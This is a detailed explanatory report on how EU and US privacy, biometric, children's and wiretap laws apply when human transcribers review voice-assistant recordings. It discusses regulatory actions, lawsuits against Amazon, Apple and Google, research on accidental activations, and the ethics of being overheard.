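| One word error rate calculated from 10,000 clips | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it | Anonymous |

The timer transcripts count as anonymous because they contain almost no information, but this also makes them poor training material. A speech recogniser probably already transcribes "set a timer for ten minutes" correctly, and the requests it could learn from tend to contain unusual names and places.

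A more detailed assessment, which the EDPB calls the contextual approach, might show that the second dataset counts as anonymous for some recipients. The company lists who might obtain the data, including through a leak, and what each of them could do with it, rather than asking whether anyone at all could identify the speakers. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute concludes that its staff can't link a table of patients to individuals, because they never met the patients and have no record of who is in the table. Transcribers working in a widely spoken language might be in a similar position. It is harder to rule out that the dozen or so people who handled all of Google's Dutch clips could identify a speaker.

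Identification also has to be reliable enough to act on. If voice-matching software returned 500 equally likely candidates, it would not have identified the speaker. But if a method can pick out one person from thousands with confidence, the recordings are not anonymous.

### A contractor transcribing for the assistant's maker

Suppose a maker sends clips to a transcription firm under random codes, with instructions on what to write down. One clip contains only the words "set a timer for ten minutes". The firm cannot identify the customer, but the maker can link the code to an account.

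The clip is personal data for both the maker and the transcription firm. The maker is the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. The firm is a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under paragraph 15 of the EDPB's draft, a processor has to judge whether data is personal from the controller's perspective. Otherwise, a company could escape the law by outsourcing the work to someone who knows less than it does.

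The maker can't avoid the role of controller just because other companies' apps run on its assistant. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) gives the example of a bank that lets customers manage their accounts by voice. The assistant's maker acts as the bank's processor, but when it reuses the customers' recordings to improve its own speech recognition, it becomes the controller for that purpose.

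Destroying the link between codes and accounts helps but may not be enough, because the maker probably still has request logs and other recordings of the same customer. If the maker can match the clip to either by its words or voice, the speaker remains identifiable to the maker, and the clip remains personal data for the firm as well.

Paragraph 15 faces a serious objection. Deloitte was also working for someone else, the SRB, which had tasked it with the valuation. If everyone who works on a controller's behalf must adopt the controller's perspective, and Deloitte was such a party, the comments were personal data for Deloitte even if it couldn't find out who wrote them. It would then be odd for the Court to discuss whether codes can make data non-personal for a recipient. If the objection is right, a transcription firm that can't identify anyone could argue that the GDPR doesn't govern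 its part of the work.

The EDPB can reply that being paid for a task doesn't make a firm a processor. A valuer must reach its own view and may choose its own methods, whereas a transcriber follows the client's instructions for each clip. The Court also said that the relevant perspective depends on the circumstances of each case. This reply seems stronger, but a court could still reject the EDPB's reading.

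A company would gain little by winning this argument. The voice assistant's maker would still be a controller with all of a controller's duties, including the duty to tell customers about the transcription firm. The firm would fall outside the law only for clips from which its own staff could not identify anyone, so the law would still cover every clip that contains a full name and a town.

### A laboratory receiving clips for its own research

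Suppose a university laboratory receives 5,000 clips to study regional accents. It decides what to investigate and how, takes no instructions from the maker and returns nothing. It resembles the institute in the EDPB's example, which receives extracts from a hospital's patient records for independent research. The laboratory may assess the clips from its own perspective, so the maker's ability to look up the accounts doesn't affect that assessment.

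Assessing the clips from the laboratory's perspective doesn't make them anonymous. A clip like Ruth Dunmore's identifies someone by itself, unlike the hospital records in the example. Unless somebody has removed every such clip, the laboratory holds a mixed set and has to treat all of it as personal data. It is then a controller itself and needs its own legal basis, notice and security.

If the maker had silenced the identifying words and disguised the voices well enough, the set might be anonymous for the laboratory and still be personal data for the maker. The maker would keep its own duties. It would also need a legal basis for the editing, because anonymising personal data is itself a use of it.

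Two changes would alter the laboratory's position. If it agreed to correct transcripts to the maker's specification and send them back, it would look much more like the transcription firm. If it was likely to pass the clips to someone who could identify the speakers, the clips would be personal data for the laboratory too, even if its own staff could identify nobody. Putting the clips on a public website for other researchers could have that effect, because the speakers' friends and relatives could listen to them.

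### When a voice counts as biometric data

The GDPR has stricter rules for special categories of data, which include information about health, religion and sex life. Biometric data also counts when a company uses it to identify a person uniquely. A transcription programme's obligations depend heavily on whether the stricter rules cover every recorded voice.

The EDPB's 2021 guidelines describe voice data as "inherently biometric personal data", but Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as the result of specific technical processing. A footnote in the same guidelines also compares voices to photographs, which count as biometric only when processed by special technical means to identify or authenticate a person. These statements can be reconciled, because the stricter rules depend on what the company does with the voice. A person typing out a recording is not carrying out biometric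 identification. The company does carry it out when its software turns the voice into a voiceprint, a numerical model of how someone speaks, and compares it with stored voiceprints, and it then needs the speaker's explicit consent.

A programme could fall under the biometric rules by accident if it used voiceprints to group clips by speaker. Comparing voices to recognize the account holder also means analysing the voices of guests, who have not agreed to anything.

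The stricter rules can apply because of what people say, even when no biometrics are involved. Ruth Dunmore's clip concerns her health, so the maker needs an exemption, such as her explicit consent, to use it. As the EDPB's draft notes, the Court of Justice has also held that a company must treat a mixed set of data as special category data if it can't process the sensitive parts separately. One message about a kidney clinic can therefore bring a whole batch of timers and weather requests under the stricter rules.

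### What the company then has to do

Once the GDPR applies, the maker needs a legal basis for human review. According to the EDPB's 2021 guidelines, it can't rely on its contract with the customer, because the assistant works without a person listening to the recordings. The ePrivacy Directive also requires consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device for any purpose other than carrying out the user's request. Consent is therefore usually the right basis for the review as well. The EDPB wants the opt-in for review to be separate from any opt-in for advertising. Apple's and Google's opt-ins are closer to this than the opt-out that Amazon introduced in 2019.

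Under the guidelines, companies should attribute consent to specific users and use unregistered users' data only to carry out their requests. A guest's clip should therefore never reach a transcriber. But a company can't easily tell a guest from the owner without analysing voices, which makes the biometric rules apply. Leaving out shared devices would avoid the problem, but it would also leave out the kitchen speakers whose recordings are hardest to transcribe. A parent has to authorise consent for anyone under 16, or under a lower age if the country has set one.

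Companies must give the privacy notice to registered users, guests and people who set off the device by accident, no later than the time of processing. The EDPB concedes that this could be especially difficult in practice. The notice must also be accurate about whether people can be identified. In its 2026 draft, the EDPB tells companies not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable, and that advice plainly covers clips that contain names.

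A maker that uses an outside firm needs a processor contract. The 2021 guidelines say the contract should expressly forbid any processing that could identify a speaker, so the maker can't also require transcribers to look up surnames. It could let them write a guess and mark it as one, although the transcript would then be less useful for training the recogniser on names.

For security, the EDPB says that reviewers should always receive pseudonymised data, and only as much as is strictly necessary. The map coordinates that some Amazon reviewers could see in 2019 would be hard to defend under that rule. The EDPB also considers it very likely that a voice assistant needs a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks and the measures against them, so a company planning human review should expect to do one.

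Deletion has several parts:

- The company has to set a storage period for each purpose. Giving customers a delete button doesn't entitle it to keep everything they leave undeleted.
- When a reviewer finds that a clip came from an accidental activation, the company should delete the clip and all associated data at once and use them for nothing. Amazon's former practice of having transcribers write out such recordings would fail this test.
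- If a customer withdraws consent, the company must stop training on the customer's clips and delete them unless another purpose justifies keeping them. It doesn't have to delete a model it has already trained, but it should reduce the risk that the model leaks personal data.
- A customer who asks for deletion should be able to have both the recording and the transcript removed.

A company will find it harder to delete a customer's recording on request if it has cut the recording's link to the account. Article 11 of the GDPR gives the company a partial defence, since a company that can show it is unable to identify a person need not keep extra data just to answer that person's requests. However, the customer may supply details that let the company find the clip, such as the date and the exact words. The EDPB doubts that a company can satisfy a deletion request by anonymising a voice recording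 instead of deleting it.

Clips transferred outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) must keep their level of protection. Companies usually meet this requirement by relying on an EU decision that the other country's law is adequate, or on standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission. Letting a transcriber outside the area stream a clip from a European server generally counts as a transfer too.

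### Hamburg's action against Google

Regulators can act quickly against human review. After VRT's report on Google's leaked Dutch clips in July 2019, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Johannes Caspar, began a procedure to stop Google's human review for three months from 1 August. The Local's *Germany orders Google to stop listening in on audio recordings* (2019) reported that three months is the longest the GDPR allows for such a provisional measure. Caspar used Article 66, which lets a regulator act urgently before national authorities have completed their usual cooperation. This was apparently the first use of the power, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google ordered to halt human review of voice AI recordings*.

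Google stopped human review before Hamburg's regulator issued an order. It told the regulator on 26 July that it had already stopped, and it then suspended the practice across the EU for three months. The regulator invited Apple and Amazon to review their own practices. Apple also suspended its programme, and regulators in Ireland and the UK began to look into the matter, as Drozdiak and Turner reported.

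According to Fortune (2019), Hamburg also opened an investigation into Facebook, which had used people to check machine transcripts of voice chats in its Messenger app. Facebook said the users had chosen to have their chats transcribed, but one participant's choice doesn't cover the others in the chat.

Google gave way early, so its suspension did not test its claim that the clips weren't linked to identifiable information, or the regulator's view of the law. Hamburg's action shows how fast a regulator can threaten a programme, but it is weaker evidence of how a court would classify a clip. Google had only weeks between the leak and the start of the procedure, which was too little time to begin working out a legal basis.

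### Which of these rules may change

The 2021 guidelines on voice assistants are final, but the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* are not. The board adopted version 1.0 for consultation on 7 July 2026, and its consultation page lists 30 October as the deadline for comments. The rule on processors is the part most worth checking in the final text. Even final guidelines only state how regulators read the law, and the Court of Justice can overrule that reading.

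The definition of personal data could change too. In November 2025 the European Commission, which had supported the SRB in the court case, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the proposal would have added to Article 4(1) that data is not necessarily personal even if it could be used to identify someone. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected, partly because of its consequences for pseudonymised data.

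The member states rejected the new definition. Their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October, keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. It would also clarify the legal grounds for using personal data to train AI, which could matter more to a transcription programme than the definition does.

None of this is law yet. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that negotiations between the institutions can't start until the European Parliament has a position, and that it had none on 25 October. In its *Ranking* (2026), the privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts. In mid-November, the *Digitaler Omnibus* page of the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned.

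The Commission's definition would probably have made little difference to unedited clips, because the maker would still have the accounts and anyone else who listened would still hear the names. It might have mattered for clips in which the identifying words had already been silenced and the voices disguised, because a recipient could have argued more easily that the sender's knowledge was irrelevant.

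## Deciding which duties apply in the United States

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so a company whose transcribers listen to American customers has to check several narrower laws. Some of these laws require less of the company if nobody can reasonably link a clip to a person, but others apply regardless. For example, wiretap law depends on whether the speakers agreed to the recording, and the law against deceptive claims depends on whether the company described its practice truthfully.

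HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, usually doesn't apply to voice-assistant recordings. It binds health-care providers, insurers and the firms that work for them. The company that makes the assistant is normally none of these, even when its smart speaker records Ruth Dunmore's message to a kidney clinic.

### Promises to customers and the FTC's test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". A company deceives customers if it misstates or hides something important to them. It can therefore break the law even if a clip identifies nobody, for instance by falsely promising that only software will hear it. Removing PII labels can make a narrow claim true, but not a broad one. "Our transcribers don't see your account name" may be true of Ruth Dunmore's clip, while "our transcribers hear only anonymous recordings"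 is false.

In its 2012 privacy report, the FTC explained when it no longer considers data reasonably linkable to a person or device. The company has to do three things:

1. Take reasonable measures to de-identify the data. It needs "a reasonable level of justified confidence" that nobody can reasonably link the data to a particular person or device, or infer anything about them from it.
2. Promise publicly to keep the data de-identified and not to try to re-identify it.
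3. Forbid re-identification in its contracts with everyone who receives the data, including service providers, and check that they comply.

Removing the account fields is often not enough for the first step. The FTC's examples of suitable techniques include deleting or changing fields, adding random noise and using only aggregate figures. Deleting fields works better for tables than for audio.

The 2012 report describes good practice and isn't binding, but the public promise gives it some legal force because the FTC can act under Section 5 against a company that breaks that promise. The report's example is Netflix, which planned to publish supposedly anonymous customer data to improve its film recommendations. After FTC staff raised privacy concerns, Netflix agreed to limit any release to researchers who accepted contractual restrictions. The FTC also takes publication into account when judging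 whether a company's precautions were reasonable, so a public collection of clips needs stronger protection than one that stays with a supervised team.

FTC staff took a stricter view in a July 2024 post about hashing, writing that "data is only anonymous when it can never be associated back to a person". Hashing turns an account number or email address into a string that looks meaningless, but the same input always produces the same string. If a maker creates the code on each clip by hashing the customer's account number, all of that customer's clips share a code. Anyone with a list of account numbers could also hash each one until a code matched.

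The staff cited cases in which the FTC had objected to this. The FTC alleged that the company Nomi had tracked shoppers through hashed device addresses, and that the counselling service BetterHelp had sent hashed email addresses to Facebook, knowing that Facebook would recover the originals.

A company could meet the 2012 test, which requires only reasonable confidence, and still face a complaint for calling its clips "anonymous". It is safer to tell customers that people may listen to their recordings, and that these listeners won't see the account name but will hear everything in the recording.

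### California's definition of "deidentified"

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives the state's residents rights over their personal information, such as the right to have a company delete it. The act applies to businesses in the state with more than $25 million in annual revenue, a threshold that rises with inflation, so it covers all the big makers of voice assistants. It does not apply to deidentified information.

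The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) defines information as deidentified if it "cannot reasonably be used to infer information about, or otherwise be linked to," any one consumer. The business must also meet conditions much like the FTC's: reasonable measures, a public commitment and contracts that bind every recipient.

Unlike the FTC's test, California's definition mentions households. The business must take reasonable measures to prevent anyone from associating the information with a household, as well as with an individual. A clip from a kitchen speaker can therefore remain personal information if the company knows which home it came from, even if it can't tell which family member was speaking.

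California also lets a business try to re-identify its own data solely to test whether its deidentification works. A company can therefore check a sample of its clips without breaking its public commitment.

Removing the account fields doesn't deidentify Ruth Dunmore's clip, because the recording still links her name to a kidney clinic. A request for a ten-minute timer could count as deidentified if the company also cut the clip's link to the household and met the other conditions. For clips that aren't deidentified, an outside transcription firm needs a written contract that forbids it to sell them or use them for its own purposes.

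The 2024 bill made explicit that personal information can exist as an audio file or as an AI system capable of outputting personal information. If someone could get a speech recogniser to reproduce a customer's name and address from its training data, the recogniser itself might count as personal information.

California's definition of biometric information is harder to apply. It covers only characteristics that somebody uses, or intends to use, to establish identity. It lists voice recordings from which someone can extract a voiceprint, which would include most clear speech. A clip used only for transcription is probably not biometric information, because nobody intends to identify the speaker from it, though a regulator could read the definition more broadly.

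### Children's recordings

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects children under 13. It applies to companies whose online services are aimed at children, and to companies that actually know they are collecting a child's personal information. These companies must notify parents, get their consent and let them delete the information. The companies also must not keep the information longer than reasonably necessary.

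Under the FTC's COPPA rule, a recording of a child's voice is still personal information after its labels are removed. The rule defines personal information to include any "photograph, video, or audio file where such file contains a child's image or voice", so a recording qualifies even if the file carries no name and the child says nothing identifying.

The FTC tightened its children's privacy rule (COPPA) in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most changes. The rule now bans companies from keeping children's data indefinitely and lists voiceprints as personal information. A company may record a child's voice without a parent's consent if it uses the audio only to answer the child's request and then deletes it immediately. A company that keeps the clip for a transcriber can't rely on that exception.

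It is harder to say when COPPA covers an ordinary household speaker, because the maker may not know who is talking. Children were the main speakers in some of the recordings that Malkin and colleagues studied. Once a transcriber has heard a six-year-old ask for a story, the company may find it difficult to argue that it didn't know a child was speaking. Human review could therefore create a duty that the company didn't have when only software handled the recording.

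### The federal case against Amazon over Alexa

The Justice Department applied both COPPA and Section 5 to Alexa in the complaint it filed for the FTC on 31 May 2023. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles. According to the complaint, Amazon's default settings kept their recordings and transcripts forever, even if a child had not used the profile for years.

Amazon gave three reasons for keeping children's voice recordings: to respond to children's requests, to let parents review the recordings and to improve speech recognition. The government argued that Amazon needed a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request, and that neither other purpose required keeping it indefinitely. In the FTC's announcement of the case, consumer protection director Samuel Levine said companies could not keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms".

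The complaint also alleged that Amazon did not delete everything customers asked it to. Until mid-2019, selecting "delete recording" removed the play button and the text from the screen, but Amazon deleted only the audio. It kept the transcript and continued using it to improve its products. It also kept some location data that Alexa app users had asked it to delete, and was still discovering such errors in early 2022.

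The government also alleged in its complaint that Amazon violated its own "least permission" policies by letting 30,000 employees access recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, whether or not their work required it. But the complaint's four counts concerned false promises about deletion, unfair handling of voice and location data, and violations of COPPA. None rested on employee access alone, and the government did not argue that having people transcribe recordings was illegal in itself.

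The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2023) settled the case on 19 July 2023. In the order, Amazon agreed to a $25 million civil penalty but neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Amazon said publicly that it disagreed with the FTC's claims and denied breaking the law. The judge approved the settlement without deciding whether the allegations were true.

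Under the order, Amazon has to:

- find child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, and delete the child's personal information within 90 days unless the parent asks to keep it or the child returns;
- delete the transcript as well as the audio when a customer asks it to delete a voice recording;
- stop using deleted information to build or improve models and other products, though it may keep using those it built before the deletion;
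- explain publicly why it keeps voice recordings and how customers can have them deleted;
- avoid misrepresenting how it keeps, deletes or limits access to voice and location data;
- run a privacy programme for the Alexa app's location data for 20 years.

That privacy programme requires yearly reviews of which employees need access to location data, but not of which employees need access to voice recordings. The order forbids Amazon from misrepresenting who has access to voice recordings, but does not limit how many employees may listen to them. Bloomberg Government's *Thirty Thousand Amazon Workers Could Access Alexa Data, FTC Says* (2023) noted that it was unclear how many employees still had access.

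Removing identifiers does affect one part of the order, Amazon's duty to delete an adult's recording on request. That duty does not cover a recording that contains no listed personal information, isn't stored with any and can't reasonably be linked to any. Amazon's warning that deletion may not reach de-identified copies is consistent with this exception. Ruth Dunmore's clip would not qualify, because she gives her first and last name, which are on the order's list. A recording of "Call Tom" might qualify, because a first name alone is not on the list. The exception doesn't cover a child's recording, because the child's voice is on the list, so Amazon must delete the recording if a parent asks.

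### Voiceprints in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 regulates biometric identifiers, which it defines as "a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry". The list includes voiceprints but not voice recordings. The act therefore doesn't cover a person typing out a clip, but it probably does cover software that measures a voice to recognize the speaker.

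Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. A guest whose voice the software measures has almost certainly not signed one. The company must also publish a retention policy and destroy the voiceprint once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue without proving actual harm, for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless.

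Removing the account name from a voiceprint doesn't avoid the act if someone could still identify the speaker by matching the voiceprint to another recording. A company has a better argument if the voiceprint can't identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the act didn't cover numerical "face signatures" that Meta had made from photos of a man who didn't use Facebook, which his friends had uploaded, because the signatures couldn't identify him. A company might make the same argument about measurements it uses briefly to tell two voices apart, but Illinois courts don't have to follow that decision.

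### Wiretap law and accidental recordings

The federal Wiretap Act defines interception as the "aural or other acquisition of the contents of any wire, electronic, or oral communication" using a device. This definition applies whether or not anyone knows who was talking. If a smart speaker unlawfully captures a conversation at dinner, removing the account number afterwards doesn't undo the interception.

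Whether a recording is lawful depends largely on consent. The federal act normally requires only one party's consent, as the lawyers Bleicher and Landis explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (2026). That consent doesn't protect a company that intercepts the conversation to commit a separate crime or civil wrong.

The California Invasion of Privacy Act is stricter. Section 632 prohibits recording a confidential communication without the consent of everyone involved. A communication is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that a party "desires it to be confined to the parties thereto". Section 631 prohibits intercepting messages in transit without authorisation, and Section 632.7 covers certain calls on mobile and cordless phones. People can sue for $5,000 per violation, so even a small error rate is expensive for a device with millions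 of users.

Ruth Dunmore addressed her speaker deliberately, so its maker can argue that she consented to the recording. The man behind her was talking to her, not to the speaker. Her consent might cover his words under the federal act, but it would not under Section 632 if their exchange was confidential. When a speaker activates by accident, nobody has made a request, so the maker has to rely on whatever the owner accepted in the terms of service, which guests have not accepted.

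### Apple, Google and Amazon in court

Customers sued Apple in 2019, alleging that Siri had recorded private conversations without the wake word and that Apple had disclosed recordings to contractors. In February 2021, Judge Jeffrey White dismissed the complaint because the customers had relied on press reports and had not adequately alleged that Siri had intercepted their own private conversations, but he allowed them to amend it. That September, he let most of the amended case proceed, deciding only that the allegations could support a claim if true.

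Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a proposed settlement filed at the end of 2024, and denied wrongdoing. Owners could claim up to $20 per device if they swore that Siri had activated unintentionally during a conversation they meant to be private. They did not have to show that a transcriber had identified them. The court scheduled a final approval hearing for August 2025.

The case against Google also concerned accidental activations, which the plaintiffs called "false accepts". In 2020 Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed some claims and allowed others to continue. Google agreed to a $68 million settlement in January 2026, again without admitting fault. The settlement was still a proposal on 27 August, when Weaver (2026) reported in *Google Assistant $68M settlement claim deadline is here* that people had only hours left to file a claim.

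The case against Amazon went further towards a trial. In July 2025, Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle allowed registered Alexa users to sue as a nationwide class under Washington State's consumer protection law. He did not rule on whether Amazon had misled them. Amazon denies wrongdoing.

The Apple and Google settlements show that a company can face years of litigation over recordings it says it never linked to an account. They do not prove that either company broke the law, since a defendant may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

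### Chatbots, meetings and smart glasses

In 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. They allege that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI misled users about how private their chats were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Hiding account names from the reviewers would not by itself refute either allegation.

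A user of Meta's AI glasses filed another proposed class action in federal court in California. He alleges that the glasses recorded several of his conversations when he had not said the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. The claim is again about accidental activation, but people wear glasses in other people's homes and workplaces, so a mistaken recording is more likely to include someone who never accepted Meta's terms.

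Two other suits that Bleicher and Landis describe test whether notice to one person is enough. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant heard that the call would be recorded. She alleges that nobody told her an outside AI company was transcribing it and would keep the information to improve its models. Her lawyers quote SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence that the company used the calls for its own purposes. In *Chamberlain v. Granola*, the plaintiff objects to a meeting assistant that records without appearing as a participant, and alleges that Granola trains on anonymised meeting data by default on some plans. The other participants allegedly never gave consent, and anonymising the data later would not supply it.

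Defendants have had more success disputing harm. In July 2026, a federal judge dismissed *Thele v. Google*, which concerns Gemini's access to Gmail, Chat and Meet. The plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed, or explained how they had been concretely harmed. They have since amended their complaint.

Customers who suspect that a transcriber heard them could face the same problem. If the company has cut the link between clips and accounts, they may be unable to find out which clips were theirs. Removing labels could then make a company harder to sue in federal court without making the recording any less revealing. State courts can be less strict about proof of harm, which is probably why Thompson sued in state court and left out the federal wiretap claim.

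### Which laws depend on identification

| Law | Trigger | Effect of removing PII labels |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | A deceptive claim or an unfair practice | Can make a narrow claim about account names true, but doesn't excuse a false claim that clips are anonymous |
| FTC's 2012 test (guidance) | Data that someone could reasonably link to a person or device | Helps, but is not enough if the speech still identifies someone |
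| California Consumer Privacy Act | Information that someone could reasonably link to a California resident or household | Takes a clip outside the act only if the clip and the company meet the full definition of "deidentified" |
| COPPA | Collecting personal information from a child under 13, through a service aimed at children or with actual knowledge | None, because the child's voice is itself personal information |
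| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Collecting a voiceprint | None if the voiceprint can still identify the speaker |
| Federal Wiretap Act | Intercepting a communication, normally without any party's consent | None, because the violation happens at capture |
| California Invasion of Privacy Act, Section 632 | Recording a confidential communication without everyone's consent | None, because the violation happens at capture |

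## Deciding which recordings people may hear

A company decides which clips to send to transcribers before it silences names or disguises voices. That decision matters more than the later safeguards, because transcribers can't learn anything from a clip they never receive. The law doesn't fully settle which clips a company should send, since it may have the device owner's valid consent and still have no good reason to let a stranger hear the owner's guests argue. The hardest cases are accidental activations, in which nobody meant to make a recording.

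### How a device starts recording by mistake

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, broke into the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo to see how it detects the word "Alexa". The detector scored sounds from 0 to 1. Above 0.57, the Echo lit up and began streaming audio to Amazon. Between 0.1 and 0.57, it classed the sound as a near miss and sent nothing. While the Echo was playing music or handling a call, the threshold dropped to 0.43, presumably because a voice is harder to pick out then.

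A higher threshold would cause fewer accidental recordings, but owners would have to repeat themselves more often. Amazon's servers check the wake word again, yet about half of the Echo's mistakes got past that check. The Echo had already uploaded a second or two of sound by the time the servers caught a mistake, and the upload could easily last ten seconds or more if they missed it. Many of the errors were near-rhymes, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa", "OK, cool" for "OK Google", and "a city" for "Hey Siri".

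People who address an assistant know that a machine is listening, and they usually say only what their request requires. Accidental recordings tend to contain the most sensitive speech because they capture what people say to each other, even though they start more or less at random.

### How often it happens

In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of television drama and comedy to seven smart speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. They used a camera to detect the lights that show a speaker is active, and discarded every activation where the subtitles contained the wake word. The highest rate was 0.95 mistaken activations an hour, on an older Echo Dot set to answer to "Echo" during the series *Riverdale*. Most activations lasted a few seconds, but on Apple's HomePod one in ten lasted ten seconds or longer.

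In the American test the HomePod made 51 different mistakes, or about one every two and a half hours. Schönherr and colleagues played 13 days of television, news and recorded speech to the same model and found eight, about a fifteenth of that rate. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Schönherr and colleagues replayed each suspicious passage ten times and dropped it if the speaker never reacted again, whereas Dubois and colleagues kept mistakes that happened once. Most of the mistakes in the American test recurred in fewer than a quarter of the replays.

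Neither laboratory rate applies in a home, where the device isn't usually a metre from a loudspeaker playing non-stop dialogue. The best evidence from real homes comes from the Alexa lawsuit in Seattle. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' evidence of one to three accidental activations per device per month, and puts them at about 1% of recordings. An Alexa device checks for its wake word about 2.4 million times a month, so even one error in a million produces two or three recordings.

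If 1% of recordings are accidental, they are rare for any one household, but a transcriber who hears 1,000 clips in a shift, the top workload that Amazon's staff in Bucharest described, would hear about ten a day. Among the Google clips that leaked in 2019, up to 15% were accidental.

Software can remove some of these clips before anyone listens, though not reliably. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) tests a filter for Samsung that estimates whether the user meant to speak to the assistant, after the recogniser has produced a transcript. The filter also learns from what users do next, such as saying "stop". At its most effective setting, it caught 43% of the accidental activations in the test set. A simpler version that didn't learn from users' reactions caught 55%, but it also rejected 21% of genuine requests with problems such as background noise or unclear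 pronunciation, and 6% of those without such problems.

An assistant that ignored a fifth of difficult requests would infuriate its users. A filter that only decides what transcribers hear can be stricter, because the company loses only one training example each time the filter wrongly rejects a clip. But at the simpler version's rates, our transcriber's ten accidental recordings a shift would fall only to four or five. The filter would also throw away the noisy and unusual speech that is most useful for training the recogniser.

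### What a Siri contractor heard

In July 2019 The Guardian published the account of an unnamed contractor who graded Siri's responses. The contractor described "countless instances" of private discussions between doctors and patients, business deals, sexual encounters and what sounded like drug deals. The most sensitive material came from accidental activations, most often on the HomePod and the Apple Watch. The contractor said Siri often mistook the sound of a zip for its wake word. The watch could also start Siri without the wake word if it detected speech after the wearer raised it. Some clips from the watch lasted 30 seconds, long enough to get "a good idea of what's going on".

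The recordings came with the user's location, contact details and app data, partly so that graders could check whether Siri had handled a request successfully. The records had no name or identifier attached, and graders couldn't easily link one recording to another. The contractor still thought it wouldn't be difficult to identify people, especially from accidental recordings in which they said names and addresses.

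The contractor also complained that Apple's suppliers had high staff turnover and did little vetting. Managers set targets and wanted graders to finish clips as fast as possible. Graders could report an accidental activation "only as a technical problem", and they had no procedure for clips that were too private to keep listening to.

Apple replied by citing the small sample, the short clips and the missing Apple ID, and added that reviewers worked in secure facilities under strict confidentiality requirements. This is compatible with the contractor's account, because Apple addressed who was listening and under what rules, while the contractor mainly objected to what they heard. However, the account comes from one anonymous person who gave no counts, so we can't tell from it how common such clips were.

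### The complaint in France

Thomas Le Bonniec did similar work in Ireland in 2019 for Globe Technical Services, an Apple subcontractor. He listened to thousands of recordings, which he said could reveal intimate moments and identify users, according to a Politico report excerpted in *French Siri Spying Lawsuit*. He took his concerns to the data protection authorities. The Irish regulator closed his case in 2022 without investigating, according to AppleInsider's *Siri's voice recording scandal lives on in new French probe*.

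The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights group, then complained to the Paris prosecutor on 13 February 2025. The complaint is formally against persons unknown. In *Plainte de la LDH auprès du parquet de Paris contre Apple*, the French member of parliament Latombe listed the alleged offences as invasion of privacy, unlawful processing of personal data and misleading commercial practice. In *Violation massive de données personnelles sensibles par Siri, l'assistant vocal d'Apple* (2025), LDH invited people who have used Siri since 2019 to come forward. After the investigation, they can authorise LDH to assert their rights.

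Prosecutors confirmed on 6 October 2025 that they were investigating and had given the case to a police force specialising in cybercrime, according to Reuters' *French prosecutors probe Apple's Siri following complaint* (2025). Apple pointed to a blog post from that January about its use of voice recordings and declined to comment further, Bloomberg's *Apple Faces Probe in France Over Voice Recordings Made by Siri* (2025) reported. When the French government answered Latombe's question on 3 February 2026, it said the case was ongoing and would not discuss it. Removing Apple IDs may not be much of a defence against claims of invasion of privacy or misleading commercial practice, because neither obviously depends on whether a listener could have named the speaker.

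### Whether being overheard wrongs someone nobody identifies

Suppose a transcriber in another country hears six seconds of a couple arguing about money. She doesn't know them and soon forgets them. Has anyone wronged the couple?

People who answer no think the harm of lost privacy comes from its consequences. The speaker suffers when an employer, an insurer or a former husband hears the recording and can connect it to them and act on it. If nobody connects the recording to the couple, their lives go on as before. Passengers on a train overhear worse, and a technician who tests a coded blood sample learns something intimate about a stranger without wronging anyone. On this view, a company should focus on removing whatever identifies people, and once it has succeeded it may let anyone listen.

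The usual counterexample is a voyeur. A man who watches a stranger undress through a gap in the curtains may never learn her name, and if she never finds out, her life goes on as before. Hardly anyone would say he did nothing wrong. One can reply that his motive makes it wrong, and that a transcriber with a quota to meet has no such motive. That is a fair defence of the transcriber, but a weaker one of the company, which had other options and still arranged for strangers to hear what happens in bedrooms.

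The comparisons to the train and the blood sample also support the companies' case less than they seem to. Passengers can see who is near them and lower their voices, and patients know that a sample goes to a laboratory, but the couple had no idea that anyone else could hear them.

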